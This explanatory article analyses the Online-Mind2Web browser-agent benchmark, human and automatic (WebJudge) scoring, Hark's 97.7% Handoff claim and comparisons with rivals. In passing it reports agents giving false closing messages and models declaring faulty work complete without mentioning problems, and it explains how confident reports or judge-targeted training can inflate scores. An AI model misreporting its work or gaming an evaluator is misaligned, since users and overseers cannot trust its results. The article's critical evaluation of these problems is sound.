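The agents of 2025 did much worse on longer tasks. Their average success rate fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 from medium to hard. Claude Computer Use 3.7 already completed 90.4% of the easy tasks. Every task counts equally toward the overall score, so each is worth a third of a percentage point. Medium tasks make up nearly half of the tasks.

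### What counts as success

One task in the paper is "Browse used Audi cars made before 2015 and sort by lowest price", on the car-pricing site KBB. The agent succeeds if it applies those filters and that sort order and the site then shows the right list. It does not have to contact a seller.

An agent that types the whole request into a search box fails, because the results may include cars that do not meet every condition. An agent that selects the right filters but never applies them also fails. The researchers instruct their automatic judge to treat ranges strictly. If a task specifies cars made before 2015, a filter for 2000 to 2014 counts as a failure because it leaves out older cars. The user might not mind if the site lists no cars that old, but an exact rule is easier to apply consistently. Under the same instructions, an agent can still succeed if it searches correctly and finds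 no cars, or if it skips a filter when the page already shows every available item.

Operator failed a similar task by searching for Mercedes-Benz cars from 2001 to 2012 instead of 2004 to 2012. Filtering and sorting errors accounted for 57.7% of its failures, and another 19.6% came from taking a wrong route through a site.

In the 2025 study, neither the human annotators nor the automatic judge relied on the agent's closing message. Some agents did not provide one, and others made false claims. Browser Use, for example, gave a list of cars near Kentwood, Michigan, that included one in Wisconsin and one in California. Ignoring these messages prevents a false report from earning a pass, but it also means the score can miss a wrong answer. On a task that asks for the economy baggage allowance on Qatar Airways, an agent could open the right page, tell the user the wrong weight and still pass.

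### Scoring by people

In the original study, at least two people labelled each run after reviewing the task, the list of actions and the screenshots. A third settled any disagreement. Xue and colleagues did not report how often the first two agreed.

The OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State team that maintains the benchmark, has since outsourced this work to Careerflow, a company that labels and evaluates data for AI developers. Careerflow became the official evaluator in July 2026. Kohli (2026), in *Careerflow is now the official human evaluation partner for Online Mind2Web*, writes that at least two trained evaluators review each run independently. Careerflow then resolves disagreements in a quality check and carries out a final review. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* gives the price as $3,500 for a full set of 300 runs, and part of that fee goes to the Ohio State group.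 Kohli writes that the company has no stake in the results. The flat fee supports this claim, but Careerflow does depend on repeat business from developers.

Careerflow does not give an agreement rate for its reviewers either. The closest available figure comes from Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. They had outside annotators judge 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web by Fara-7B, a small browser model from Microsoft. On the tasks with two raters, the pair agreed about success or failure 79.6% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for:

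κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater chooses "success". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The annotators' kappa was 0.57, which implies that they would have agreed about 53% of the time by chance. They closed a little over half of the remaining gap.

The annotators then saw the verdicts and reasoning of an automatic judge that Rosset and colleagues had built. They changed 16.6% of their decisions, nearly always from success to failure, after the judge identified a mistake they had missed. Some may have deferred to a confident explanation, but a wrong date in one of 40 screenshots is easy to overlook. People who review runs quickly are therefore likely to score them somewhat too high.

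Clearer tasks help annotators agree. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) audited all 643 WebVoyager tasks and found many vague or inconsistently worded. It reports that annotators agreed 95.9% of the time after the tasks and the rules for judging them were clarified. Online-Mind2Web's creators had already removed ambiguous tasks, so its official reviewers may agree more often than the Fara-7B annotators did. They should also agree more easily about a very good agent, because fewer of its runs are doubtful.

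A change of evaluator can still matter when scores are high. *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026), from the startup Yutori, reports that the company measured its Navigator n1.5 agent at 94.5% and that the official review raised this to 97.3%. The revision cut the agent's apparent failure rate from 5.5% to 2.7%.

### Scoring by WebJudge

Because human review is slow and expensive, Xue and colleagues also built an automatic judge, WebJudge. It uses a language model in three steps.

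First, the model lists the task's requirements, or key points. For the Audi task, these would be that the cars are used, are Audis and date from before 2015, and that the list starts with the lowest price. The model must not add its own requirements.

Second, the model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those rated 3 or higher. Earlier judges either used only the last screenshot, which may not show whether the agent set a filter correctly, or gave the model every screenshot at once, which was too much to process reliably in long runs.

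Third, the model receives the task, the key points, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions, and decides between success and failure.

With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, WebJudge agreed with the human verdict on 85.7% of runs, averaged over the six agents. Its success rates differed from the human ones by an average of only 3.8 points. The second figure looks better because opposite errors cancel out. People passed 184 of Operator's 300 runs and WebJudge passed 175, a difference of only nine. But the two disagreed on 49 runs. If x is the number of runs that only people passed and y the number that only WebJudge passed, then

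x + y = 49 and x − y = 9,

so x = 29 and y = 20. WebJudge rejected 29 runs that people had accepted and accepted 20 that they had rejected.

WebJudge's errors don't cancel out for a nearly perfect agent, because such an agent has few failures that WebJudge could mistake for successes. WebJudge rejected about 16% of Operator's successful runs. If it rejected the same share of runs from an agent that people passed on all 300 tasks, that agent would score about 84%.

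WebJudge can also pass runs that should fail. In the Fara-7B runs, Rosset and colleagues found that it agreed with human labels only 64% of the time and passed 40% of the runs that people had failed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to WebJudge because the annotators had already seen the rival judge's reasoning when they gave these labels. Rosset and colleagues also counted false statements by the agent as failures, while WebJudge does not consider the agent's closing message. Even so, the low agreement shows that the 85.7% figure may not hold for other agents or for a different definition of success.

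### Why the two scores are not interchangeable

The Ohio State group keeps separate leaderboards for human and automatic scores. Careerflow now requires both evaluations for leaderboard submissions and treats the human score as the main result. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator* (2025) lists both scores for five agents, including an earlier version of Yutori's own agent.

| Agent | Human score | WebJudge score | Difference in points |
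|---|---|---|---|
| Yutori Navigator n1 | 78.7% | 64.7% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% | 11.7 |
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 3.0 |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% | 13.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% | −4.3 |

Claude 4.5 has the lowest human score but the second-highest WebJudge score, so no fixed correction could convert one kind of score into the other. For the two Claude models, some of the difference may come from differences between the runs, since Yutori took the human scores from Google and measured the automatic ones in its own system. Careerflow, which has a commercial reason to stress the gap, says WebJudge is typically 6 to 10% off the true success rate, but three of the five differences here are even larger.

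Developers do not always say which scoring method they used. OpenAI reported 92.8% for GPT-5.4, and Yutori notes that this figure comes from the automatic leaderboard and that OpenAI did not disclose how it evaluated the runs. Ranking it directly against a score of 97% from human graders would be a mistake, because the actual gap between the two agents could be smaller or larger than the scores suggest.

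### Tasks that expire and tasks that everyone can see

Live websites make the test realistic, but they change. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the maintainers replaced 46 tasks, about 15% of the set, and recorded the changes on the dataset's page, *Online-Mind2Web*. They try to keep each replacement on the same website and at a similar length, but the match is not exact. The hard group has apparently grown from 74 tasks to 76, since Gemini's 55.4% on hard tasks corresponds to 41 out of 74, but Navigator n1's 71.1% fits 54 out of 76 and no whole number out of 74.

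Tasks with fixed dates expire fastest. One is to find computer science courses at Berkeley for autumn 2023, and an agent can complete it only while the university keeps the old timetable online. Yutori avoids this problem in its own benchmark, Navi-Bench, by filling in current dates whenever it runs a test. Site redesigns can also make tasks that stay valid easier or harder, so two agents tested months apart do not face quite the same test.

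The tasks are also public. Anyone who agrees to share contact details can download them, and the Ohio State group asks developers not to train on them. Outsiders cannot check whether a company with private training data has complied. A developer can also comply but run the 300 tasks repeatedly, adjusting the agent's instructions until it stops failing. This would improve the agent's score more than its ability on unfamiliar sites.

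The benchmark also has little room left to separate the best agents, because their scores are so high. Yutori describes it as essentially solved, and Careerflow reports that an agent called Blink got a perfect score. The maintainers plan to revise the simple tasks once agents reach this point.

### What the tasks leave out

Kohli says the benchmark includes "checking out", but none of the paper's 20 sample tasks requires the agent to sign in or pay for anything. Most require it to find or list something, and a few require it to make something, such as a meme with a frog in the background. These limits are sensible for a public test on live sites, but they exclude the part of an errand where a mistake is most expensive.

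Agents also start on a specified website, and the leaderboard's rules forbid starting from Google instead. This makes the comparison fairer and prevents the shortcut that worked so well on WebVoyager. But a person who wants a dentist or a cheap flight often does not know which site to use, and the test omits the work of choosing one. This makes the test easier than using the web as a whole, as does the exclusion of CAPTCHA-protected sites.

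The success rate does not account for time or unwanted side effects. Xue and colleagues measured efficiency separately, dividing an agent's steps on each successful task by the number a person needed. Operator averaged 2.6 times the human number and spent up to 44 minutes on difficult tasks. WebJudge's instructions contain no rule against extra actions, such as adding a warranty to the basket. Rosset and colleagues count such actions as failures, which is closer to how a customer would see them.

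### One run per task

A leaderboard submission consists of 300 runs, one for each task. This is enough to estimate an agent's average success rate, but not to predict whether it would succeed at the same task on another run.

Suppose two agents both score 90% on the 300 tasks. The first always completes the same 270 and fails the other 30, while the second has a 90% chance of success on every task. If each agent tried every task five times, the first would succeed all five times on 90% of the tasks, but the second would do so on only about 59% (0.9^5). The first agent is more useful for regular errands because its user can learn which tasks it fails.

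Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference with

C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²,

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of attempts at task t that succeed. A task that an agent always completes or always fails contributes 1, and a task that it completes half the time contributes 0. The first agent in the example would score 1 and the second 0.64. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task on two other benchmarks, one for general assistants and one for customer service. They found that consistency remained low even in recent models that were much more accurate than older ones.

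Repeated tests of computer-use agents have shown the same problem. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that Agent S3, running on GPT-5, completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% all ten times.

Rabanser and colleagues work at Princeton University, which also hosts HAL, an independent leaderboard for AI agents. HAL's *Online Mind2Web* page lists 22 results, each from a single run. The highest score is 42.33%, for GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness; the same model scored 32.00% in another harness. All the models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how current agents perform. The HAL team has paused updates with new models to work on measuring reliability.

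Repeatability becomes less of a concern as the average score rises. If an agent averages 98% and its attempts are independent, it will complete at least 90% of the tasks in all five runs, however its failures are distributed. This holds only for the benchmark's own tasks, and only if the average is accurate.

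## What the 97.7% score consists of

The official leaderboard dates Handoff's entry August 4, 2026, the day before Hark announced the product. Human reviewers from Careerflow judged the runs. The copy of the leaderboard on Careerflow's site lists Handoff's success rates as 100% on easy tasks, 95.04% on medium tasks and 100% on hard tasks. The overall score of 97.67% corresponds to 293 of the 300 tasks, so Handoff failed seven, all of them medium.

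The medium score fits 134 successes out of 141 tasks. That is two fewer medium tasks than in the original paper, which matches the hard group's apparent growth to 76. The table compares Handoff with three other entries from Careerflow's copy and adds the number of failures each overall score implies.

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall | Failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hark Handoff | 100% | 95.04% | 100% | 97.67% | 7 |
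| Yutori Navigator n1.5 | 100% | 96.5% | 96.1% | 97.3% | 8 |
| Yutori Navigator n1 | 90.1% | 76.2% | 71.1% | 78.7% | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 77.1% | 71.3% | 55.4% | 69.0% | 93 |

### Why hard tasks could go better than medium ones

Older agents did much worse on longer tasks. SeeAct completed 60.2% of easy tasks but only 8.1% of hard ones, according to Steel.dev's *Online Mind2Web Leaderboard*, which collects scores from many sources. Handoff's results do not follow this pattern, and Navigator n1.5 did about equally well on medium and hard tasks.

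Luck could explain Handoff's result, though not easily. If the agent were equally likely to fail medium and hard tasks, seven failures among these 217 tasks would all be in the medium group about 5% of the time. If it were twice as likely to fail hard tasks, the probability would be below 1%. Both figures assume that the failures were independent. The benchmark has only about two tasks per website, but a site that blocks the agent could still cause two failures at once. If the seven failures had only four separate causes, the 5% would rise to about 18%.

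The levels Xue and colleagues assigned also reflect only a task's length, and a short task can fail for other reasons. TinyFish, a company with a rival agent, reports that its agent failed a task on the data science site Kaggle because the site blocked it as a bot. The agent completed the task on a later run through a different proxy, a server that relays traffic so that it seems to come from elsewhere.

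Small details can also cause a failure. Careerflow reviewed runs by another agent, Blink, and found one that had answered from a list of "top buys 2026" when the task asked for 2025. In another run, Blink did the task correctly, but the requested chart was just below the visible part of the page. Hark does not appear to have said which seven tasks Handoff failed, so outsiders can't tell whether those failures had similar causes.

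Handoff's perfect score on the 76 hard tasks is fairly good evidence that task length alone no longer causes it much trouble. It is weaker evidence that the agent never fails on hard tasks, because an agent that failed 2% of them would still complete all 76 about one time in five.

### Yutori and a lead of one task

Yutori, whose Navigator n1.5 is second on the leaderboard, is a startup that sells finished agents and the models behind them. Its products include Scouts, which monitors websites and reports changes, and Delegate, which does office work such as researching sales prospects and drafting replies. The company released Navigator n1.5 in May 2026, and Careerflow and the benchmark's creators evaluated it in June. According to Yutori's *What's New* (2026), three reviewers judged the runs independently, borderline cases got a further check, and the benchmark's creators verified the results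 by hand.

Navigator n1.5 completed 292 tasks, one fewer than Handoff. A confidence interval gives an idea of how much such a score could vary by chance. For success rates close to 100%, statisticians often use the Wilson interval, because the simplest method can give a range that is too narrow or extends past 100%. Its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With n = 300, the formula gives a range of 95.3% to 98.9% for Handoff and 94.8% to 98.6% for Navigator n1.5. Nearly everything in one range is also in the other.

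Two agents that both had a true success rate of 97.5% would tie only about one time in ten, and more than a third of the time they would finish at least four tasks apart. A lead of one task is therefore almost no evidence that Handoff is better. If the true rates matched the observed ones, a test would need about 34,000 runs of each agent to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Comparing the agents task by task might reduce that number, but it would still be far larger than 300.

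These intervals cover only chance variation between runs or between similar tasks, and the scores have other sources of error. A different verdict on a single run would tie the top two. The official review of Navigator n1.5 raised Yutori's self-measured score by more than eight tasks, far more than the gap between the top two. The runs also took place about two months apart, and the websites may have changed in between.

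The next entry, ACT-2, is further behind, at about 92.7%, or 278 tasks, on the official leaderboard. ACT-2 is a system from the company Enhans that uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Its 95% interval runs from 89.1% to 95.1%, just below Handoff's interval. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap of 15 tasks, although changes to the websites could account for part of it.

Careerflow's copy lists ACT-2 at only 57.3%, with 81.9% on easy tasks, 54.5% on medium and 35.1% on hard. Steel.dev gives the same four figures for an older Enhans agent, the August 2025 version of ACT-1. Someone almost certainly copied the old numbers into the new row. Careerflow's page therefore makes Handoff and Yutori look much further ahead of the other agents than they are.

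### The rivals Hark chose

Hark did not mention Yutori in its press release. It compared Handoff only with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which are much better known. Handoff leads those models by about 5 percentage points or more, but it leads Yutori's Navigator n1.5 by a third of a point. The three rivals' scores also appear in a chart that Yutori published about two weeks earlier, with its own agent at the top.

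Hark beat a model that scored 92.8%, almost certainly GPT-5.4. Enterprise DNA (2026) and VentureBeat both name that model, though some press accounts name GPT-5.5. Steel.dev traces the score to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.4*, and rounds it to 93.0%. Yutori noted in its post on Navigator n1.5 that GPT-5.5 had no reported score on the benchmark.

Google's 69.0% also appears under two names. VentureBeat attributes it to Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the leaderboard lists Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model Google made for operating a browser. The leaderboard's name is more precise. Yutori uses both names for the same score, which may be how the confusion began. The score was also old when Hark announced Handoff. In the file list for the OSU NLP Group's *Online_Mind2Web_Leaderboard*, the human verdicts for Google's agent are in a file dated September 29, 2025, ten months before Handoff's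 entry.

The evaluators behind these scores used different methods, as Yutori's notes to its chart explain.

| System | Score | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Hark Handoff | 97.7% | Human reviewers at Careerflow |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | OpenAI's own, with an undisclosed method |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.1% | Browserbase's own automatic judge |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | Human reviewers, for the official leaderboard |

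Browserbase, which supplied the figure for Anthropic's model, makes a toolkit for building browser agents. Neither its figure nor OpenAI's corresponds to a whole number of successes in 300 tasks, since 92.8% would be 278.4 tasks and 84.1% would be 252.3. The evaluators must have left out some tasks, averaged several runs or given partial credit. Leaving out tasks that no longer work is reasonable, but it means the agents were not all tested on the same tasks.

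Handoff's 97.7% is 13.6 points higher than Opus 4.8's 84.1%. Navigator n1 scored 14 points higher when judged by humans than when judged automatically, so a difference in scoring method could in principle account for the whole gap. Steel.dev also lists a score of 90.53% for the older Claude Opus 4.6 in a program called Agent Browser Protocol, whose developer published the results for every task. This suggests that 84.1% may be too low for Anthropic's models. The developer may have used a more generous judge, but it would be surprising if the older model were really better at browsing.

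The lead over OpenAI has better support. OpenAI's own figure is hard to interpret, but ACT-2, a system built on GPT-5.4, has a similar score on the human leaderboard, so it did worse than Handoff under the same kind of evaluation. The gap of nearly 29 points with Google is too large to attribute to scoring, but Google's model was from the previous year. Hark could have made a fairer comparison by running its rivals' latest models itself and sending their runs to Careerflow along with its own. At the list price, the reviews would have cost $3,500 per model.

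### Models and the software around them

Every figure on the leaderboard measures a model together with its harness, though accounts of the launch often present the scores as a contest between models. In the launch post for its first agent, Yutori uses "Navigator" for the agent, including the company's browser infrastructure, and "n1" for the model inside it. Handoff is likewise the name of a whole system, and Hark has not published a score for its model in anyone else's harness.

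A developer can improve a score by changing only the harness. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use scored 69.0% on the official leaderboard and 65.0% in Stagehand, Browserbase's toolkit, although different judging methods may explain some of the gap. A harness's tools can also change how the agent works. Besides clicking and scrolling, Navigator n1.5 can use tools that run code on a web page to read its contents directly. In one of Yutori's demonstrations, it needed 22 steps to collect information from a crowded page without these tools and 5 steps with them.

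Handoff's customers get the model and harness together, so the combined score is the relevant one for them. It is less informative about Hark's ability to train models. Handoff might beat a GPT-5.4 system because Hark's model chooses better actions, because its harness handles pop-ups and slow pages better, or because its servers are blocked less often. Testing GPT-5.4 in Hark's harness and Hark's model in a rival's harness would help separate these explanations.

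### Who checked the runs

Reviewers at Careerflow, a separate company, decided which of Handoff's runs succeeded, using recordings that Hark supplied. Nobody outside Hark appears to have repeated the test, and few outsiders could have done so before the public release in October. There is therefore some truth in both the launch report that said outside evaluators had scored Hark's result and the one that said it had no independent validation.

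The developer of the agent under review hires and pays Careerflow. In its work for Blink, Careerflow shared a channel with the developer, sent daily reports and suggested ways to improve the agent. Such close contact can improve the data. Careerflow noticed, for example, that the recorded click positions did not line up with Blink's screenshots. But the contact also makes the reviewers less detached from their client than "independent" suggests. Kohli writes that Careerflow now applies the same process to every submission. Yutori describes a final check by the benchmark's creators, which would be a useful safeguard, but Hark does not mention one for Handoff in its press release.

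Reviewers who see only recordings also cannot easily tell whether the developer sent its first attempts. Suppose an agent completes 97% of tasks on average and its results vary independently from run to run. If its developer ran the full benchmark three times and submitted the best run, the expected score would be about 97.8%. Repeating only the failed tasks would help even more. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would reach 99% with one retry of each failed task. Careerflow charges $10 for each additional trajectory after the full set, so developers can pay for reviews of single tasks. Its price list does not explain when such a review may change a leaderboard score.

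There is no sign that Hark selected its runs in this way, and the seven remaining failures suggest that it did not retry until every task passed. TinyFish, whose own agent scored 90.0%, stated that its results came from single attempts without human help and published the traces of all 300 runs.

Hark does not appear to have published its trajectories, and Careerflow keeps its clients' data confidential. The OSU NLP Group's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* offers the human verdicts for each task as a download. A listing of the files from around March 2026 contained no trajectories, and its newest file, from November 2025, covered Navigator n1. If the group adds Handoff's verdicts, outsiders will be able to identify the seven failed tasks and check whether Navigator n1.5 failed the same ones, but they would need the screenshots to check the verdicts themselves.

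Handoff should also have a WebJudge score, since every leaderboard submission needs one. Neither Hark's press release nor Careerflow's table includes it. It would probably be lower than 97.7%, but would allow a closer comparison with agents that have only automatic scores.

### Whether it was the highest score ever

Hark called its result the "top-ever score" on the benchmark. Blink had already announced a perfect score on February 5, 2026, in a blog post titled *Online-Mind2Web*. Careerflow reviewed Blink's runs too, although it was not yet the benchmark's official evaluator. It still advertises Blink's result on the same page as the leaderboard, where Handoff is first and Blink is not listed.

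The two results may not be comparable. Careerflow referred the run with the wrong year to Blink's team for a decision and marked the run with the hidden chart for another attempt. If Blink's 100% includes repeated attempts, it was easier to achieve than completing every task the first time. Hark's claim holds for the official leaderboard, but not if Blink's result counts.

Browser Use, one of the startups that Mehta listed as Hark's competitors, had also reported 97.0%, or 291 tasks, before Handoff appeared. It used its own automatic judge, so it is unclear exactly how it compares with Handoff. Other agents were already scoring close to the maximum when Hark previewed Handoff.

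Handoff was still first on Careerflow's copy of the leaderboard in late November 2026, with Navigator n1.5 second. Developers have little to gain from challenging Handoff on a test where it missed only seven tasks, and Yutori has already turned to a broader test. *Navigator n2* (2026), which Yutori published three weeks after Hark's announcement, opens with results from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of general computer use, and introduces a model that operates whole desktop computers as well as browsers.

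## Results on other tests, and the claims about price and speed

Hark also tested Handoff on Microsoft's WebTailBench v2 benchmark and on an internal test. It ran two rival models on both, using its own harness and automatic judge.

| System | WebTailBench v2 | Hark's internal test |
|---|---|---|
| Hark Handoff | 68.6 | 83.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.3 | 75.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.9 | 80.5 |

Handoff came second on Microsoft's test and first on Hark's. Both rivals already had successors, and VentureBeat pointed out that Hark's comparisons left out GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.

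### What WebTailBench tests

Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) introduced WebTailBench in *Fara-7B*, together with Microsoft's small browser model. They thought existing benchmarks neglected common errands such as applying for jobs, looking for a house and buying several things at once. For example, Online-Mind2Web had only three tasks about flights, and about a quarter of its instructions were simply to "browse", "find" or "view" something.

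The test has 609 tasks in 11 categories. A language model proposed the tasks from real web pages, and human annotators checked that each was achievable. The table includes the scores of the original study's best agent, which Microsoft built on GPT-5.

| Category | Tasks | GPT-5 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 56 | 62.5% |
| Flights | 51 | 60.1% |
| Hotels | 52 | 68.6% |
| Restaurants | 52 | 67.9% |
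| Activities | 80 | 70.4% |
| Ticketing | 57 | 58.5% |
| Real estate | 48 | 34.0% |
| Jobs | 50 | 49.3% |
| Shopping lists | 51 | 66.0% |
| Price comparison | 57 | 67.3% |
| Compositional tasks | 55 | 51.5% |

Most tasks in the first eight categories take place on one site. In one, the agent has to request an outdoor table at a restaurant in Tallahassee and add a note about a peanut allergy. Tasks in the last three categories combine several steps or sites. One compositional task requires the agent to find an unemployment prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and compare it with the highest US rate in 2001.

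A language model judges whether the agent succeeded. An agent gets full credit for correctly reporting that tickets have sold out or that a restaurant takes no reservations. Microsoft ran each task three times, averaged the results and stopped any attempt after 100 steps. It restarted an attempt up to five times if the browser or connection failed, but not if the agent got the task wrong. Microsoft selected tasks that need no login and trained Fara-7B to stop before a payment, so a "purchase" in this benchmark probably ends at the checkout.

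Microsoft designed the original tasks to stay valid through at least November 2025 and said it might refresh them periodically after that. *Fara-1.5* (2026) reports results on an intermediate version, 1.5, with an outcome score for completing the task and a process score for how the agent went about it. Fara-7B scored 38.4% on the original benchmark but 24.1% for outcome on version 1.5, so either the tasks became harder or the scoring became stricter.

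It is unclear what version 2 changed. If it kept both the outcome score and the process score, Hark's 68.6 could be either, and the two can differ widely. On version 1.5, Microsoft's newer model, Fara1.5-9B, scored 32.3% for outcome and 64.5% for process.

The differences between the three systems are also small. Handoff was 3.7 points behind GPT-5.5 and 1.7 ahead of Opus 4.8. If version 2 has about 609 tasks and each system attempted each task once, chance could easily shift the gap between two of them by five points, so the order could change if Hark repeated the test.

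### How Hark's harness and judge affect the scores

Running every model in the same harness makes a comparison fairer, but some models will suit that harness better than others. A model trained to give click positions on a grid from 0 to 999 will miss its target if the harness expects screen units. Hark had months to fit its harness to its own model and little reason to spend as long fitting it to a rival's.

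The harness could also have helped rivals such as GPT-5.5, if Hark's software describes pages clearly or websites rarely block its servers. In Princeton's tests on Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 scored about ten points higher in one harness than in another, more than the gap between any two systems in Hark's results.

The judge can likewise raise or lower a score. Let s be an agent's true success rate, a the share of its failures that the judge passes, and b the share of its successes that the judge rejects. The reported score is then

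s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a.

If a judge passes 20% of failed tasks and fails 10% of successful ones, an agent that truly succeeds 90% of the time scores 83%, and one that succeeds 70% of the time scores 69%. The better agent's lead shrinks from 20 points to 14. A more lenient judge that passes 40% of failed tasks and every successful one would give them 94% and 82%.

The agents' ranking can change if the judge makes different mistakes with different agents. Suppose two agents both succeed on 80% of tasks, but one writes such confident closing reports that the judge passes a quarter of its failures. That agent scores 85%, while the other scores 80% if the judge makes no mistakes about it. A five-point difference would be enough to produce Handoff's 2.7-point lead over Opus 4.8 on the internal test. Handoff would have a further advantage if Hark had used the same judge to give rewards during training,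 because the model would have learned what that judge accepts. Hark does not appear to have said whether it did.

People would not necessarily have given higher scores than Hark's judge. They did score most of the agents that Yutori compared on Online-Mind2Web higher than an automatic judge did. But when the company Browserbase had people check Fara-7B on WebVoyager at Microsoft's request, they put its success rate at 62%, compared with 73.5% from the automatic judge. The two figures come from separate runs, but Awadallah and colleagues report that human scores were lower for every model checked.

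Hark also chose the tasks for its internal test. Developers usually build such tests around the tasks they want their product to do, then study the failures and fix them, so a lead on an internal test is weaker evidence than the same lead on an outside benchmark. The WebTailBench result is more credible because Hark ran the test itself and still published a comparison that it lost.

### Why one agent can score 97.7% and 68.6%

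Handoff's two public benchmark results are 29 points apart, with the lower score on WebTailBench, and that test's difficulty may not explain the whole gap. In Microsoft's 2025 results, the original WebTailBench was not consistently harder than Online-Mind2Web. Microsoft's GPT-5 agent scored 57.7% on Online-Mind2Web and 60.4% on WebTailBench, and Fara-7B scored 34.1% and 38.4%, but an older OpenAI model scored 42.9% and 25.7%. Later versions are probably harder, since Fara-7B's outcome score on version 1.5 was ten points below its Online-Mind2Web score.

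Some of the gap may come from the scoring. People judged Handoff's runs on Online-Mind2Web, where an agent can pass by reaching the right page even if its closing message is wrong. Many WebTailBench tasks ask for an answer, such as the price and start time of a fishing trip in Moorea, and an agent that misreads the price has failed the user. Tasks that span several sites also give an agent more chances to fail. An agent that succeeds on any one site 90% of the time would finish about 73% of tasks that need three sites.

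Blocked and expired tasks could lower every system's score, though Online-Mind2Web's creators and maintainers have removed many of them. On WebTailBench, Awadallah and colleagues attribute the low scores on real estate tasks to websites' defences against bots. The three systems Hark compared came from different companies but finished within six points of one another, as would be expected if the same obstacles stopped all of them. A strict judge would have a similar effect.

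Developers have also been able to study Online-Mind2Web's public tasks and correct their agents' mistakes since spring 2025. For someone who wants to book a hotel or compare prices, Handoff's lower score on WebTailBench is probably the better guide to how often it will need help, because that test is closer to the intended use.

### How reliably other agents browse

Independent tests of other agents show a similar spread. In December 2026, the best models scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, according to Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026). The models worked only from screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, and a program checked the saved files. Several models lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving, and most of the remaining mistakes came from misreading the screen.

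The models were much worse at detecting these mistakes. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the model reported the work as done and mentioned no limitations, so a user relying on these reports would have missed nearly nine in ten of the faulty results.

Shopping agents did far worse in a test by the payments company Visa. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, reported that they failed nearly half the time, with Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse scoring highest. Online shops may be harder for agents because their layouts differ, products sell out, and many sites try to block bots, while Excel looks much the same for every user.

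The most widely quoted criticism of browser agents that summer was based on a different test from Online-Mind2Web. On September 3, 2026, TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* reported on a study by Decodo, a company that sells tools for collecting data from websites. Decodo scored 45 agents out of two on each of ten functions, including filling in forms, making purchases and working across several tabs. No agent earned full marks, and Claude for Chrome and Amazon Nova Act came first with 18 points out of 20. Purchases had the lowest average score, 0.43 out of two.

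According to *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test* (Lagonsin, 2026), Decodo first scored how clearly each company documented each function in public material, then tested selected claims in practice. These points are therefore not success rates. In a column for The Next Web, Decodo said it tested "a handful" of claims. One agent completed two of ten real tasks, and the agent with the best documentation score got stuck on complex layouts and a simple CAPTCHA.

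The average for purchases is low largely because most agents got no points. Six agents received full marks, accounting for 12 of the roughly 19 points awarded. If Decodo gave only whole points, at least 31 of the other 39 agents must have scored zero. Those agents may have tried and failed, or their makers may not have offered purchases or documented them. The scores therefore don't fully support TechRadar's summary that agents often reach the checkout but can't complete a purchase.

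The study is more useful as a survey of what companies promise. Of the 35 tools with documented multi-step tasks, 51% had no documented confirmation step before an irreversible action. Seven of the 17 tools that could run in the background also had no documented confirmation step.

Neither news report names Handoff among the agents in the study. Hark had not yet released it to the public, so Decodo could hardly have tested it without special access.

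### The price per token

Hark gave Handoff's price as $0.18 per million input tokens and $2.37 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5. Input tokens are what the model reads, mainly pages and the history of the task, and output tokens are what it writes. Handoff's input price is 3.6% of GPT-5.5's and its output price is 7.9%, so the claim of less than a tenth holds for both.

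Suppose an errand uses 500,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. The cost is

- Handoff: 0.5 × $0.18 + 0.01 × $2.37 ≈ $0.11
- GPT-5.5: 0.5 × $5 + 0.01 × $30 = $2.80

These quantities are realistic. Microsoft compared its own and other developers' agents on WebTailBench, and their averages ranged from about 117,000 to 659,000 input tokens per task.

Nobody outside Hark seems to have been able to buy Handoff at its token prices. Hark said in its press release that it "can serve" the agent to users at this price, but at the time they could only sign up for later access. Hark then released Handoff in October as part of a subscription, whereas OpenAI's customers could buy tokens at $5 and $30. Hark's uneven figures look more like an estimate of its own running costs than a price list. If so, Hark compared what it spends with what OpenAI charges, which also has to cover research, staff and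 any profit.

### The price of a finished errand

An agent's token use depends heavily on how many steps it takes, because it usually rereads the history before each action. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *DigDig / May 5, 2026* (2026) gives this as the reason that input accounts for most of the cost of coding agents. If the first step needs b input tokens and every step adds s tokens to the history, the total input over n steps is

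nb + s × n(n − 1)/2.

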